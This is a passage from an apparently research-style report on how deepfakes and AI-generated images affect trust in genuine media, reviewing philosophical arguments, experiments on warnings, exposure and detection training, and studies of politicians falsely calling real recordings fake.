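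News publishers make a similar claim. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* has advertised itself with the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." In *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, written for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, Price (2025) says that AI misinformation can deepen loyalty to trusted news brands while undermining trust in the media overall.

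These pledges are evidence of what sellers believe. A brand that keeps paying photographers gives up the savings AI would bring, so it presumably expects something in return. It might expect customers to pay more for human work, but it could equally want to avoid embarrassment, even if no one would pay more. McDonald's in the Netherlands, for example, withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after viewers complained.

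The pledges are also narrow, since neither company has promised to avoid AI where customers won't see it. Aerie still uses it for tasks such as adjusting the lighting in its pictures, and Coterie uses it in its operations.

PYMNTS reports that Aerie's sales rose 23% in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the AI pledge from that of the clothes, the prices or the no-retouching promise Aerie made in 2014. In a Gartner survey of 1,539 American consumers, half said they would rather buy from brands that avoid generative AI in their marketing. This is a stated preference, and a later section uses auctions and prices to examine whether people pay accordingly.

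People also have to believe the claim that a work is human-made. The cookware brand Le Creuset paid the video artist Ian Padgham to spend days shooting footage and editing it by hand, frame by frame. Commenters asked whether the video was AI-generated, and some still did not believe Le Creuset when it said no.

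## The view that people still want the genuine but can no longer rely on evidence

The commenters who refused to believe Le Creuset must have cared whether a person had made its video, or they would not have asked. But no answer convinced them. Several philosophers fear that this could become normal, with people wanting true records as much as ever but lacking good enough evidence to recognize them.

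In the payment model from the first section, *V* would stay the same while *c* and *u*, the buyer's trust in certified and uncertified photographs, both fell. People might then pay less for a certificate without caring any less about what is genuine.

### What a video is worth as evidence

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry, including genuine ones. Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, that usually show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Fallis takes his measure of information from Brian Skyrms. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga describe it in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), the measure compares the probability that a video would exist if an event had happened with the probability that it would exist if the event had not. The video carries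 information about the event only if the first probability is higher, and it carries more as the ratio of the first to the second increases.

*Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) retells Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and their coloured bands warn predators off. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same bands. Where both live, the bands are a less reliable sign of venom, but the coral snakes are just as dangerous.

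Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a degree of belief:

odds after seeing the video = odds before × (chance of the video if the event happened ÷ chance of the video if it did not).

Suppose a video seems to show a minister pocketing an envelope of cash. Before seeing it, a viewer thinks it equally likely that the minister did or did not take the money. If the minister took it, there is a 30% chance that someone filmed it and the video came out. If not, any such video must be forged. When forgery takes a film studio, the chance of that might be 0.3%. The video is then 100 times more likely to appear if the minister took the money than if not, so the viewer should be 99% sure that the minister took it. If easy forgery raises the chance of a fake to 10%, the video is only three times more likely to appear if the minister took the money, and the viewer should be only 75% sure.

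| Chance of a fake if nothing happened | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% | 3% |
| 30% | 1 | 50% | 1% |

In the last row, the video has no value as evidence. The right-hand column covers accusations that seemed far-fetched before the video appeared, which are the ones people most need evidence for. The video may be a genuine recording of the same event in every row.

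Looking closely at a video helps only a little. If viewers judged videos as well as the students in *SynCred-Bench* judged images, a video that passed their inspection would raise their confidence that it was genuine from 75% to 83%, and one that failed would lower it to 64%.

Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trusted video partly because it took so much money and time to fake, unlike a sketch or a spoken claim. Easier forgery does not make all videos equally unreliable. Harris argues that the damage depends on how likely someone is to make and spread a convincing fake, even if no such fake exists yet. Software can fake a politician's slur as easily as a platitude, but hardly anyone has a reason to fake the platitude, so a video of it remains good evidence. Videos of friends and family also mostly keep their value, unless those people are likely to make convincing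 fakes as pranks.

### How recordings keep speakers honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that deepfakes threaten the reliability of testimony as well as recordings. Most people learn about public events from what others tell them, and those others have a reason to be truthful when they know a recording might expose a lie.

Sometimes a recording disproves a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he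 soon resigned.

Rini thinks the quieter effect matters more. People describing a public event know that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, so they have a reason to be truthful even if no recording turns up. After President Trump fired FBI director James Comey, Comey alleged that Trump was retaliating against him for refusing to help suppress an inquiry into Russian election interference. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers took their absence as support for Comey, who must have known when he spoke that tapes might exist.

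Recordings can play this part only while people treat them as stronger evidence than someone's word. Rini, who had visited the Temple of Concordia in Sicily, noticed something wrong in a nineteenth-century painting of it. A photograph showed that the painter had chosen an impossible viewing angle. If viewers came to see videos as they see paintings, a video would be only as reliable as its maker's reputation, and it could not settle a dispute between two witnesses.

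Rini expects the change to come through public quarrels. In one imagined case, a politician says something offensive on a video call to a news programme, and the politician's staff claim the caller was an actor using live face-swapping software. Experts argue for weeks over lip movements and blinks, and opinion splits by party. Whoever is right, everyone has seen that a public figure can plausibly disown a recording, so others have less reason to fear being recorded.

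The step from there to more lying is conjecture. Rini suspects that people have misreported events less often since cameras became common, but offers no measurements, and limits the claim mostly to public events because few people expect to be recorded at home. If Rini is right, the video is weaker evidence for the viewer in the Bayesian example, and so is the eyewitness testimony they would rely on instead.

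### Why doubt spreads to genuine items

People rarely check what others tell them. Rini treats accepting someone's word as the default, which listeners abandon when they learn something that counts against the speaker or the claim. The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, whom Rini quotes, holds that viewers likewise believe photographs unless they have a reason not to.

A reason to doubt a picture or recording used to concern that particular item, such as a shadow that fell the wrong way or a seller with a record of forgery. The possibility that AI could have made something applies equally to every picture and recording. Anyone can raise it without investigating, and nothing in a clip can rule it out, since a good enough fake would look the same.

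In the numerical example, doubt spreads when a viewer applies the 10% figure to every clip. That figure may be about right for a clip of a minister with an envelope, but it is far too high for one of a village fair. Viewers who make this mistake will doubt genuine items, as the viewers in *Synthetic Realities* often did. Even fakes that fool nobody may add to this doubt because, as Harris points out, they make people aware that fakes exist. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* adds that a loss of trust would weaken the justification videos give for any belief, so even viewers who still believed genuine videos would be less justified in doing so.

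Doubt about whether a video is real can do harm even when nothing has been faked. In late 2018, after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video that some opponents claimed was machine-generated. According to Rini, that now seems unlikely, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. A politician caught on tape can exploit the same doubt by calling the tape fake.

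### Who pays for the checking

Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing* that people have limited time and energy, so it helps to have sources they can trust without much checking. When forgery is easy, people lose the time and energy that such sources saved them. Making a fake used to take equipment, skill and time, but now most of the work falls to the audience, who have to check it. If a million people each spend ten seconds examining one doubtful clip, they spend nearly 2,800 hours in total, and many will still guess wrong. A newspaper's picture desk might settle the question in an afternoon.

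Many people will not make the effort to check what is genuine. Harris notes that someone can be confident of telling real science from fraudulent science and still find that doing so takes too much work. Others may protect themselves by following less news, which spares them some falsehoods but also leaves them with fewer true beliefs. Like Ovadya's inbox owner, they would be resigned rather than indifferent.

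Doubt also harms honest people. Anyone can say that a clip looks like AI, but the person who shot it then has to find the original file, a second angle or a witness. This burden is heaviest for people who are unlikely to be believed without a recording. Rini mentions the smartphone videos that Black Americans have used to show police brutality to a disbelieving public. If nobody trusts video, a police spokesman still has the authority of the office, which a bystander lacks.

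### Forged photographs are old

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that recordings never had the independence Rini attributes to them. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Someone who looks at a news photograph likewise relies on photographers, editors and publishers to follow certain rules. People already break those rules with misleading edits, false captions and footage played at the wrong speed. Deepfakes are another way to break them, so they make the evidence somewhat worse without changing its nature.

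The history supports this, since trust in photographs grew despite decades of fakery. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who used multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph's accuracy from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert put the heads of Paris Communards on actors' bodies to illustrate the Commune's atrocities. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite scenes in the 1920s. But by the late 1890s American reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and press photographers came to use it against colleagues who doctored their pictures. Habgood-Coote credits this professional commitment to truth, more than any change in cameras, with making news photographs trustworthy.

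This is good evidence that distrust need not be permanent, but it gives less reason to expect it to lift quickly. The change took decades, and it happened at newspapers, which could fire a photographer who cheated, an option that doesn't exist for anonymous accounts. Even if the damage is a matter of degree, it can be large. A viewer who is 99% sure will be wrong about one such video in a hundred, while one who is 75% sure will be wrong about one in four, which is too often for a careful newspaper to print an accusation.

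Another part of Habgood-Coote's reply is out of date. Habgood-Coote argued that most deepfakes were crude and that realistic ones took large sets of images, technical knowledge and considerable computing power, but by late 2025 a Sora user could get a realistic clip from a written prompt. Better software need not lead to more deception. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that whether people believe visual misinformation does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. But Rini is worried about distrust, which can grow even if the fakes deceive nobody.

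Rini had also considered the objection that public life survived Photoshop. It did so partly because people could check a photograph against video. When a 2019 picture seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for footage and found that the moment looked only slightly less strange on video. People have nothing comparable to check video against. Forgers can now also produce more footage when someone doubts the first clip. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, saying that none of the more than 100 reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because hardly anyone could have forged both so quickly. A second video is much weaker evidence if a forger can make it as easily as the first.

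Atencia-Linares and Artiga are optimistic for a different reason. Animals go on heeding signals that others sometimes fake, because sender and receiver often share an interest in honesty, faking tends to be harder than signalling honestly, and some species punish cheats. Photography has had similar protections. Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that even if fakes outnumbered genuine videos, trusting video could still be worthwhile if most of the fakes were harmless, such as clips of cats. By the Bayesian figures, trusting a video that is 75% likely to be genuine is worthwhile as long as the harm from a false belief is less than three times the benefit of a true one. At 99%, the harm could be nearly 99 times the benefit. It can therefore be reasonable to go on believing cat videos but unwise to believe the one of the minister, where a mistake would do more harm.

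They concede that video could lose its force as evidence if fakes became as easy to make as genuine recordings, and for short clips that has largely happened. They also expect forgers to hold back because they need an audience that trusts video. But some propagandists don't need that trust. Harris describes a strategy of spreading contradictory stories until people hesitate to believe anything, and those who use it gain when trust collapses.

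### What should happen if the view is right

If this view is right, people should keep saying that they want genuine material, perhaps more strongly than before. They should also call more genuine items fake without getting better at identifying fakes. If they caught more fakes and raised no more false alarms, they would be learning to tell the two apart, which would count against the view.

They should also spend less effort examining content and more checking who published it. In Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis advises people to consider a video's source and whether its content is plausible, and to stop treating video as the gold standard. Harris thinks attention to sources can preserve a good deal of knowledge. Parents who trust a neighbour need not worry about Halloween sweets from that house, even if sweets have been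 sabotaged elsewhere. In the Bayesian example, an outlet careful enough to keep the chance of a fake at 0.3% would restore the viewer's confidence to 99%, however many fakes circulated on other channels. Researchers could test this shift by showing people the same clip under a trusted name and under an unknown one. The difference in how much people believe the clip should grow as synthetic media spread.

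Whether this view or the scarcity view is right depends on whether people find such sources. If they do, *c* stays high while *u* falls, and careful outlets can charge more, much as Campante and colleagues expect. If they distrust outlets as well, they will pay little for a guarantee they do not believe. They might also choose outlets by party, as Rini expects them to judge disputed recordings, and then accept a forgery that suits their side.

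## Does exposure make people doubt genuine media?

If people still want genuine media but can no longer rely on evidence to identify it, we would expect them to call more genuine items fake without getting better at catching fakes. To test this, some researchers told people about fakes and then asked them to judge real material, while others showed people synthetic media first. Learning that fakes exist is different from watching a lot of them, and there is much more evidence about the effects of learning about them.

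### Early experiments with warnings

The best-known experiments date from 2020, when few people had seen a political deepfake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the same speech with face-swapping software. About 1,400 Americans each watched one version. Half saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people convincingly appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say that this clip was fake.

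Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. It therefore made people more suspicious of both videos but didn't help them tell the two apart, which they also couldn't do without the warning.

The second experiment used real footage of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants all knew Romney's party, so the clip might well have surprised them. Of those who saw no warning, 24.2% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw one. The warning raised average agreement by 0.26 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also reduced the share who correctly answered that Romney had once supported women's access to abortion by 14.1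 percentage points.

The same mistake can do harm outside an experiment. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman accused of deepfaking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her admitted relying on the "naked eye".

The experiments probably overstate how much doubt an ordinary news report about deepfakes would create. A notice headed "WARNING" directly above a clip looks like a comment on that clip, whereas people usually hear about deepfakes long before they watch a particular video. Ternovski and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the doubt faded, and they caution that other ways of informing voters might not have the same effect. Many people in 2020 may also not have known that AI can fake a video. Most now do, so the same warning may change their judgements less.

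### Information about generative AI

A later experiment, *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), used a more natural kind of information and found a smaller effect. In November 2023, 897 Canadian adults took part. One group watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and Midjourney, including a fake picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about using the same tools to make art, including a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A third group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four false, AI-made ones, and said whether each event had ever happened.

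Most people who saw the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe, but their judgements changed much less than this suggests. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times those of the group that saw no video, so someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake would now call about 54% fake. The shift was about the same for genuine and false news, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart. The art video's effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the disinformation video's effect.

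Even the 1.16 is uncertain. It comes from an analysis that counted each of the roughly 7,200 answers separately, although each person gave eight and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. This can make an effect look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person a single score for their lean towards "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly.

A shift of four percentage points would still matter where most news is genuine. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 items someone sees are genuine. If that person becomes four points more likely to call any item fake, they will catch two more fake items and reject 38 more genuine ones.

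### Watching synthetic video

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested how watching AI videos, rather than hearing about them, affected 100 people. One group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the other first watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgement, and less social connection.

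This is the most direct evidence that exposure itself makes people doubt genuine media, and it suggests that being open about AI content does not prevent the doubt. But the study was small. If the groups were equal, with 50 people in each, it could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Participants also saw the genuine videos immediately after the AI ones, so the doubt might fade within the hour. Because everything in the second phase was human-made, the study can't show whether the AI videos also made people better at catching fakes.

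Some of this doubt may be reasonable, since a viewer who has just watched several AI clips has good reason to expect another. It would be a mistake to expect the same of a broadcaster's news bulletin, but Wolf and colleagues did not test whether viewers do this.

Suspicion also changes how people watch. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eye movements and found no significant difference in where they looked between real and AI-generated videos. The researchers conclude that viewers' behaviour depends on what they believe about a video, and that people who suspect AI look for anomalies to confirm it. Real footage contains plenty of odd shadows and awkward movements, so a viewer who looks hard enough will often find something. This could help explain why viewers called 36% of genuine clips AI-generated in *Synthetic Realities*, though that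 figure alone doesn't show how many they would have doubted if nobody had mentioned AI.

Watching AI video does not always make people suspicious. In the Sora comments that Shen and colleagues analysed, one user described wondering what the people in a house would think, before remembering that they did not exist. Tulin and colleagues found that people familiar with generative AI were less likely to call news fake. These people may also differ in age or education, so the finding does not prove that familiarity reduces suspicion. But if doubt simply grew with exposure, we would expect the opposite.

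### One photograph shown in four ways

Adena, Alabrese, Capozza and Leader's experiment, described earlier, examined whether doubt about a picture affects how people treat the outlet that published it. The researchers showed 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, from the academic news site The Conversation, with either a real photograph from the agency EPA or a matching image made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line of text under the picture, which credited the agency for the photograph or said that the image was AI-generated. The researchers assigned people to the four versions at random.

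After reading, participants could ask for the outlet's free weekly newsletter. Only then did the researchers ask whether the image had been AI-generated.

| What participants saw | Said the image was AI | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

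Without any text under the picture, people were slightly more likely to call the real photograph AI than the AI image, so they could not tell the two apart. With the credit and the label, they were 8.7 points more likely to call the AI image AI, a small improvement given that the answer was in the text. Almost half of those who saw the AI label still said the image was not AI, although people in every group spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Many had presumably not noticed the label or had forgotten it.

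Some of the 47.2% who said the real news photograph was AI-generated were probably guessing. They had to answer yes or no from memory, with no option to say they were unsure. If 80% of participants had no idea and answered at random, about 40% of all participants would have said "AI" without doubting the photograph. An earlier question about their familiarity with AI may also have put the possibility in their minds. The result is good evidence that people could not tell the pictures apart, but weaker evidence that they distrusted the real one.

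The newsletter figures barely differed between the four versions. Adena and colleagues' samples were large enough to rule out average effects above about 5.5 to 7.8 points, but not smaller ones. The larger difference, about 10 points, was between people who said the image was AI and people who said it was not. Within either group, the picture they had actually seen made little difference.

This also explains why, among people who misidentified the picture, those shown the AI image were about 10 points more likely to want the newsletter than those shown the photograph. The first group believed their picture was real, and the second believed theirs was AI. The comparison is therefore another measure of the gap between people who believed the picture was real and people who believed it was AI, and it does not show that the AI image itself attracted readers.

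### Why the ten-point gap may not be an effect of doubt

Participants saw a randomly assigned picture, but their beliefs about it were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect an existing dislike of the outlet. They also decided about the newsletter before answering questions about the picture, so someone who had just turned it down might have looked for a reason and blamed the picture.

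Adena and colleagues tried to get around this by using the text under the picture, which they had assigned at random. The text is what statisticians call an instrument, because it pushed people towards one belief or another for reasons unrelated to their existing attitudes. If people pushed towards believing the picture was made with AI then think worse of the outlet, the belief is a likely cause. These people did rate the outlet's quality lower. The estimate for newsletter sign-ups was also negative, but too imprecise to be informative.

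That imprecision is expected, because the credit and the label together changed beliefs by only about 10 points. If believing that a picture was AI cut sign-ups by 10 points, changing the belief of one person in ten would cut them by one point overall. Chance can easily produce differences of up to five points between two groups of about 700 people, so the experiment could not have detected the effect this way even if it exists.

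The result for quality ratings is stronger evidence, but it also has a weakness. An instrument is valid only if it affects the outcome solely through the belief, and a credit or an AI label might also affect ratings directly. For example, an agency credit looks professional, and an AI label may suggest that the outlet is saving money, whatever people later remember about the picture. A few participants also took the label on the picture as a sign that AI had written the article, so their doubt spread to the text.

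### What undecided viewers say they would guess

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, report a result that looks like widespread distrust. They asked 192 people to judge whether images were real or AI-generated, and half of the images were AI-generated. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw subjects such as wars, disasters and political events. The researchers then asked which answer participants leaned towards when unsure. In the everyday group, 70% said AI, compared with 89% in the other group. Li and colleagues call this a crisis of trust and worry most about news, where people may doubt genuine pictures of important events.

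The participants' own judgements suggest the opposite. Both groups correctly accepted about 80% of the real images, but the group that saw wars and disasters recognised only 40% of the AI images. Everyone saw equal numbers of real and AI images, yet that group answered "AI" only 30% of the time, compared with 39% for the everyday group.

A rough calculation shows how large the conflict is. Some of the images were photographs or scans of printed or displayed pictures, which made them hard to judge, and participants felt at least somewhat certain about only 23% of these. If they had answered "AI" for 70% of the other 77%, as the everyday group's replies would suggest, more than half of their answers about these images would have been "AI", but only about a third were.

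People may have been describing how suspicious they thought they ought to be, or how they felt after seeing dozens of images, many of which they could not classify. The 70% and 89% figures come from people's descriptions of how they guessed, not from their actual guesses. Surveys in which people say they no longer trust what they see online may exaggerate doubt in the same way.

### Trust in news since generative AI

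Experiments last minutes, but repeated surveys can show whether trust has fallen over the years in which synthetic media spread. For its annual *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute asks people in many countries how much they trust the news and whether they worry about telling real from fake online. According to VERA Files' *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, overall trust in news in the Philippines fell to 28% in the 2026 edition. Concern about what is real and fake online was 66%, almost unchanged from a record 67% a year earlier.

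If growing worry about fakes had caused the fall in trust, surveys should probably show that worry rising too. Worry may already have been too high to rise much, but then something else must explain why trust fell in this particular year. Trust ratings for most news brands in the survey changed by no more than about three points between 2025 and 2026, and mostly lay between the high 50s and mid-60s. Filipinos were thus much more willing to trust a named outlet than "the news" in general. This would fit the idea that people retreat to sources they know when they doubt everything else, though people in many countries probably trust their favourite outlets more than the press as a whole for reasons that predate synthetic media.

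Long-term trends don't settle the question either. Most of the Philippine brands had lost about three to ten points since the survey first measured them. But Adena and colleagues note that trust in news has been declining in many countries since 2015, years before AI could make a convincing picture from a written prompt. Political conflict, economic trouble and changes in how people get their news all affected trust over the same period, and no country can serve as a comparison because synthetic media reached them all. The concern question also covers false information in general, including ordinary lies by politicians.

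A better test would follow the same people over time and compare those who saw much more synthetic media with otherwise similar people who saw less. Even if such a test found lower trust, that might not mean less interest in news. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, discussed in a later section, reminding readers of AI misinformation raised both their concern and their use of the newspaper.

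### Teaching people to look closely

Because warnings make people more suspicious of everything, researchers have looked for training that teaches people to recognise fakes without reducing their trust in real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons: written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections; the same tips with an example image for each; a game in which people clicked on the errors; practice with feedback but no tips; and an explanation of how image generators work.

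Afterwards, 1,112 Americans, including a group that received no lesson, each judged ten AI images and five real ones. The last column of the table gives their discernment, calculated as in the first section.

| Lesson | AI images caught | Real images accepted | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 45 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 52 |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 54 |
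| Spotting game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 47 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 44 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 48 |

Tips with example images raised the share of AI images people caught by 13 points, and written tips alone raised it by 7.5. The other three lessons made no significant difference. Tips with example images also caused the largest drop in the share of real images people accepted as real, at 4 points, compared with 1 point for written tips.

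Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their data can't establish this for the two sets of tips that improved detection. They counted an effect as negligible only if the whole range of plausible values lay within 5 points of zero, and neither set of tips met that standard. For tips with example images, the range ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. The evidence is consistent with no harm, but also with a loss larger than the gain from the written tips. One reason for the uncertainty is that each person judged only five real images, so a single mistake changed their score by 20 points.

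Everyone in the experiment, including the group that received no lesson, also knew that some of the images might be fake. That group may therefore already have been more suspicious than people scrolling through an ordinary feed. The experiment measured how much doubt a lesson added, so it could not detect any doubt the task itself created.

Two weeks later, 764 of the participants judged a new set of images. Those who had studied the example images caught 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for people who had received no lesson, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. They accepted 80.2% of the real images, compared with 81.7% for the group without a lesson. Geissler and colleagues gave only one short lesson, so people may need refreshers to keep what they learned.

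Li and colleagues found that a lesson can even make people more willing to accept real images. Between two rounds of judging, participants studied a few more examples of original, repeatedly shared and re-photographed images. The share of AI images they recognised rose from 42% to 56%, and the share of real images they accepted rose from 78% to 82%. No group went through both rounds without the examples, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

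Whether training that lowers trust in real images is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If tips with example images raise the detection rate for fakes by 13 percentage points and lower acceptance of real images by 4, they reduce total mistakes only where more than about 24% of the images people see are AI-made. Written tips have a smaller gain and a much smaller loss, so their threshold is about 12%. These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A voter who rejects a real recording of a bribe may do more damage than one who believes a trivial fake image, and in that case the thresholds would be higher.

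## Do false claims of fakery pay? Evidence on the liar's dividend

A politician filmed taking a bribe would benefit if voters rejected the video. Calling it a fake used to achieve little, because hardly anyone could have forged one. In a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that deepfakes change this. Once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a genuine recording can claim it is fake. They called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend.

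The warnings described in the previous section made people doubt genuine clips that nobody had disputed. A liar disputes one recording and has an obvious motive, so listeners might discount the denial.

### Two kinds of denial

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work, using two strategies they had seen politicians adopt. The first creates uncertainty about the facts, as when Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". The second rallies supporters by blaming opponents for the story. Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work best on independents, who have no side to defend, and rallying on members of the politician's own party, who want a reason to stay loyal.

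Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarizes the denials that the researchers wrote. In the first, the politician says "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the second, the politician says "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and adds that supporters know who is on their side. Because a pilot study had shown the phrase "fake news" to be divisive, the researchers had the politician call the story false and misleading instead. When the evidence was a video, the politician called it a deepfake.

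### Five experiments

Between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults took part in five experiments. Each read or watched a report of a real incident in which a politician had made an offensive remark, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. The politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Todd Akin and Tim James, according to the study's supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*. None held or was seeking office at the time. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see either an invented response from the politician or no response.

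| Study | Date | Participants | Evidence | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Both denials, no response |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Both denials, no response, denial followed by a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty denial, plain denial, apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Both denials, no response |
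| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Both denials, no response |

Participants rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and Schiff and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score. Among people who had read about the remark, the uncertainty denial raised that score by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying denial by 0.21, averaged over the four studies that compared them with no response. In Study 1, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

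These are sizeable effects for one short statement, but the conditions favoured the politician. The denial came straight after the accusation, and no reporter responded to it. The researchers also cropped news banners out of the videos and removed most other signs of who had published the story, so participants could not rely on the reputation of a newspaper they trusted.

### Who the denials won over

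Schiff and colleagues found gains in support among all three political groups. The rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. They describe both strategies as broadly effective, with no backlash from opponents.

The full spread of answers in the supporting material gives a less dramatic picture. These are the shares in Study 4 who agreed, or strongly agreed, that they would support the politician after reading about the remark:

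| Participants | No response | Uncertainty denial | Rallying denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Independents | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Opposing party | 3% | 6% | 4% |

In the opposing party, the share who strongly disagreed fell from 72% to 55% after the uncertainty denial and to 59% after the rallying one. Most of those people moved only to mild disagreement, which raises the average score but wins hardly any votes. Only 12% of the Study 4 sample were Republicans, so "own party" there mostly means Democrats judging Jackson and Murtha. But Studies 1 and 5, which had more Republicans, show the same pattern. The denials raised support in the politician's own party by 8 to 18 percentage points, while support in the opposing party stayed level or fell. A false denial therefore mainly helps a politician keep their own supporters, though it may also help if opponents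 who disagree less strongly are less eager to vote.

### Silence, apology and a plain "no"

Study 3 compared the uncertainty denial with two older responses, an apology and a simple denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty denial beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. The simple denial was not significantly better than the apology or significantly worse than the uncertainty denial.

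Chesney and Citron expected liars to profit from public awareness of fakes, but in this experiment a politician who invoked that awareness did little or no better than one who simply denied the claim, which politicians have always been able to do. Plain denials may also work better than they used to, because people now think of misinformation without being prompted, but an experiment run in a single year can't show this.

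The denials probably worked partly by making people doubt that the politician had made the remark. In Study 5, 44% of people who saw no response believed the politician had said it, compared with 36% after the uncertainty denial and 35% after the rallying one. Belief did not change significantly in Studies 1, 2 and 4, but the question in those studies was whether "the story" was true, which participants could have taken to mean either the scandal or the politician's account of it.

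General trust in the media did not fall after a denial in any of the four studies that compared a denial with no response. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after an apology, probably because an apology confirms that the reporters got the story right.

### A fact-check removes the gain

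In Study 2, some participants read the uncertainty denial followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that it had found evidence the politician did make the comments. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but with the fact-check the effect was −0.01.

The result is encouraging but fragile. The 0.08 gain was of borderline statistical significance and smaller than the gains in the other studies, so the fact-check had little to undo. The fact-check also came last, whereas a real politician can repeat the denial for weeks. And people may never see the fact-check. At the end of the study, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on links that explained how to spot fake news and deepfakes.

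### Does video still resist?

When participants watched the politician make the remark, the uncertainty denial did not raise support in Study 1 or Study 4. The rallying denial did not raise support in Study 1 either, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in Study 4.

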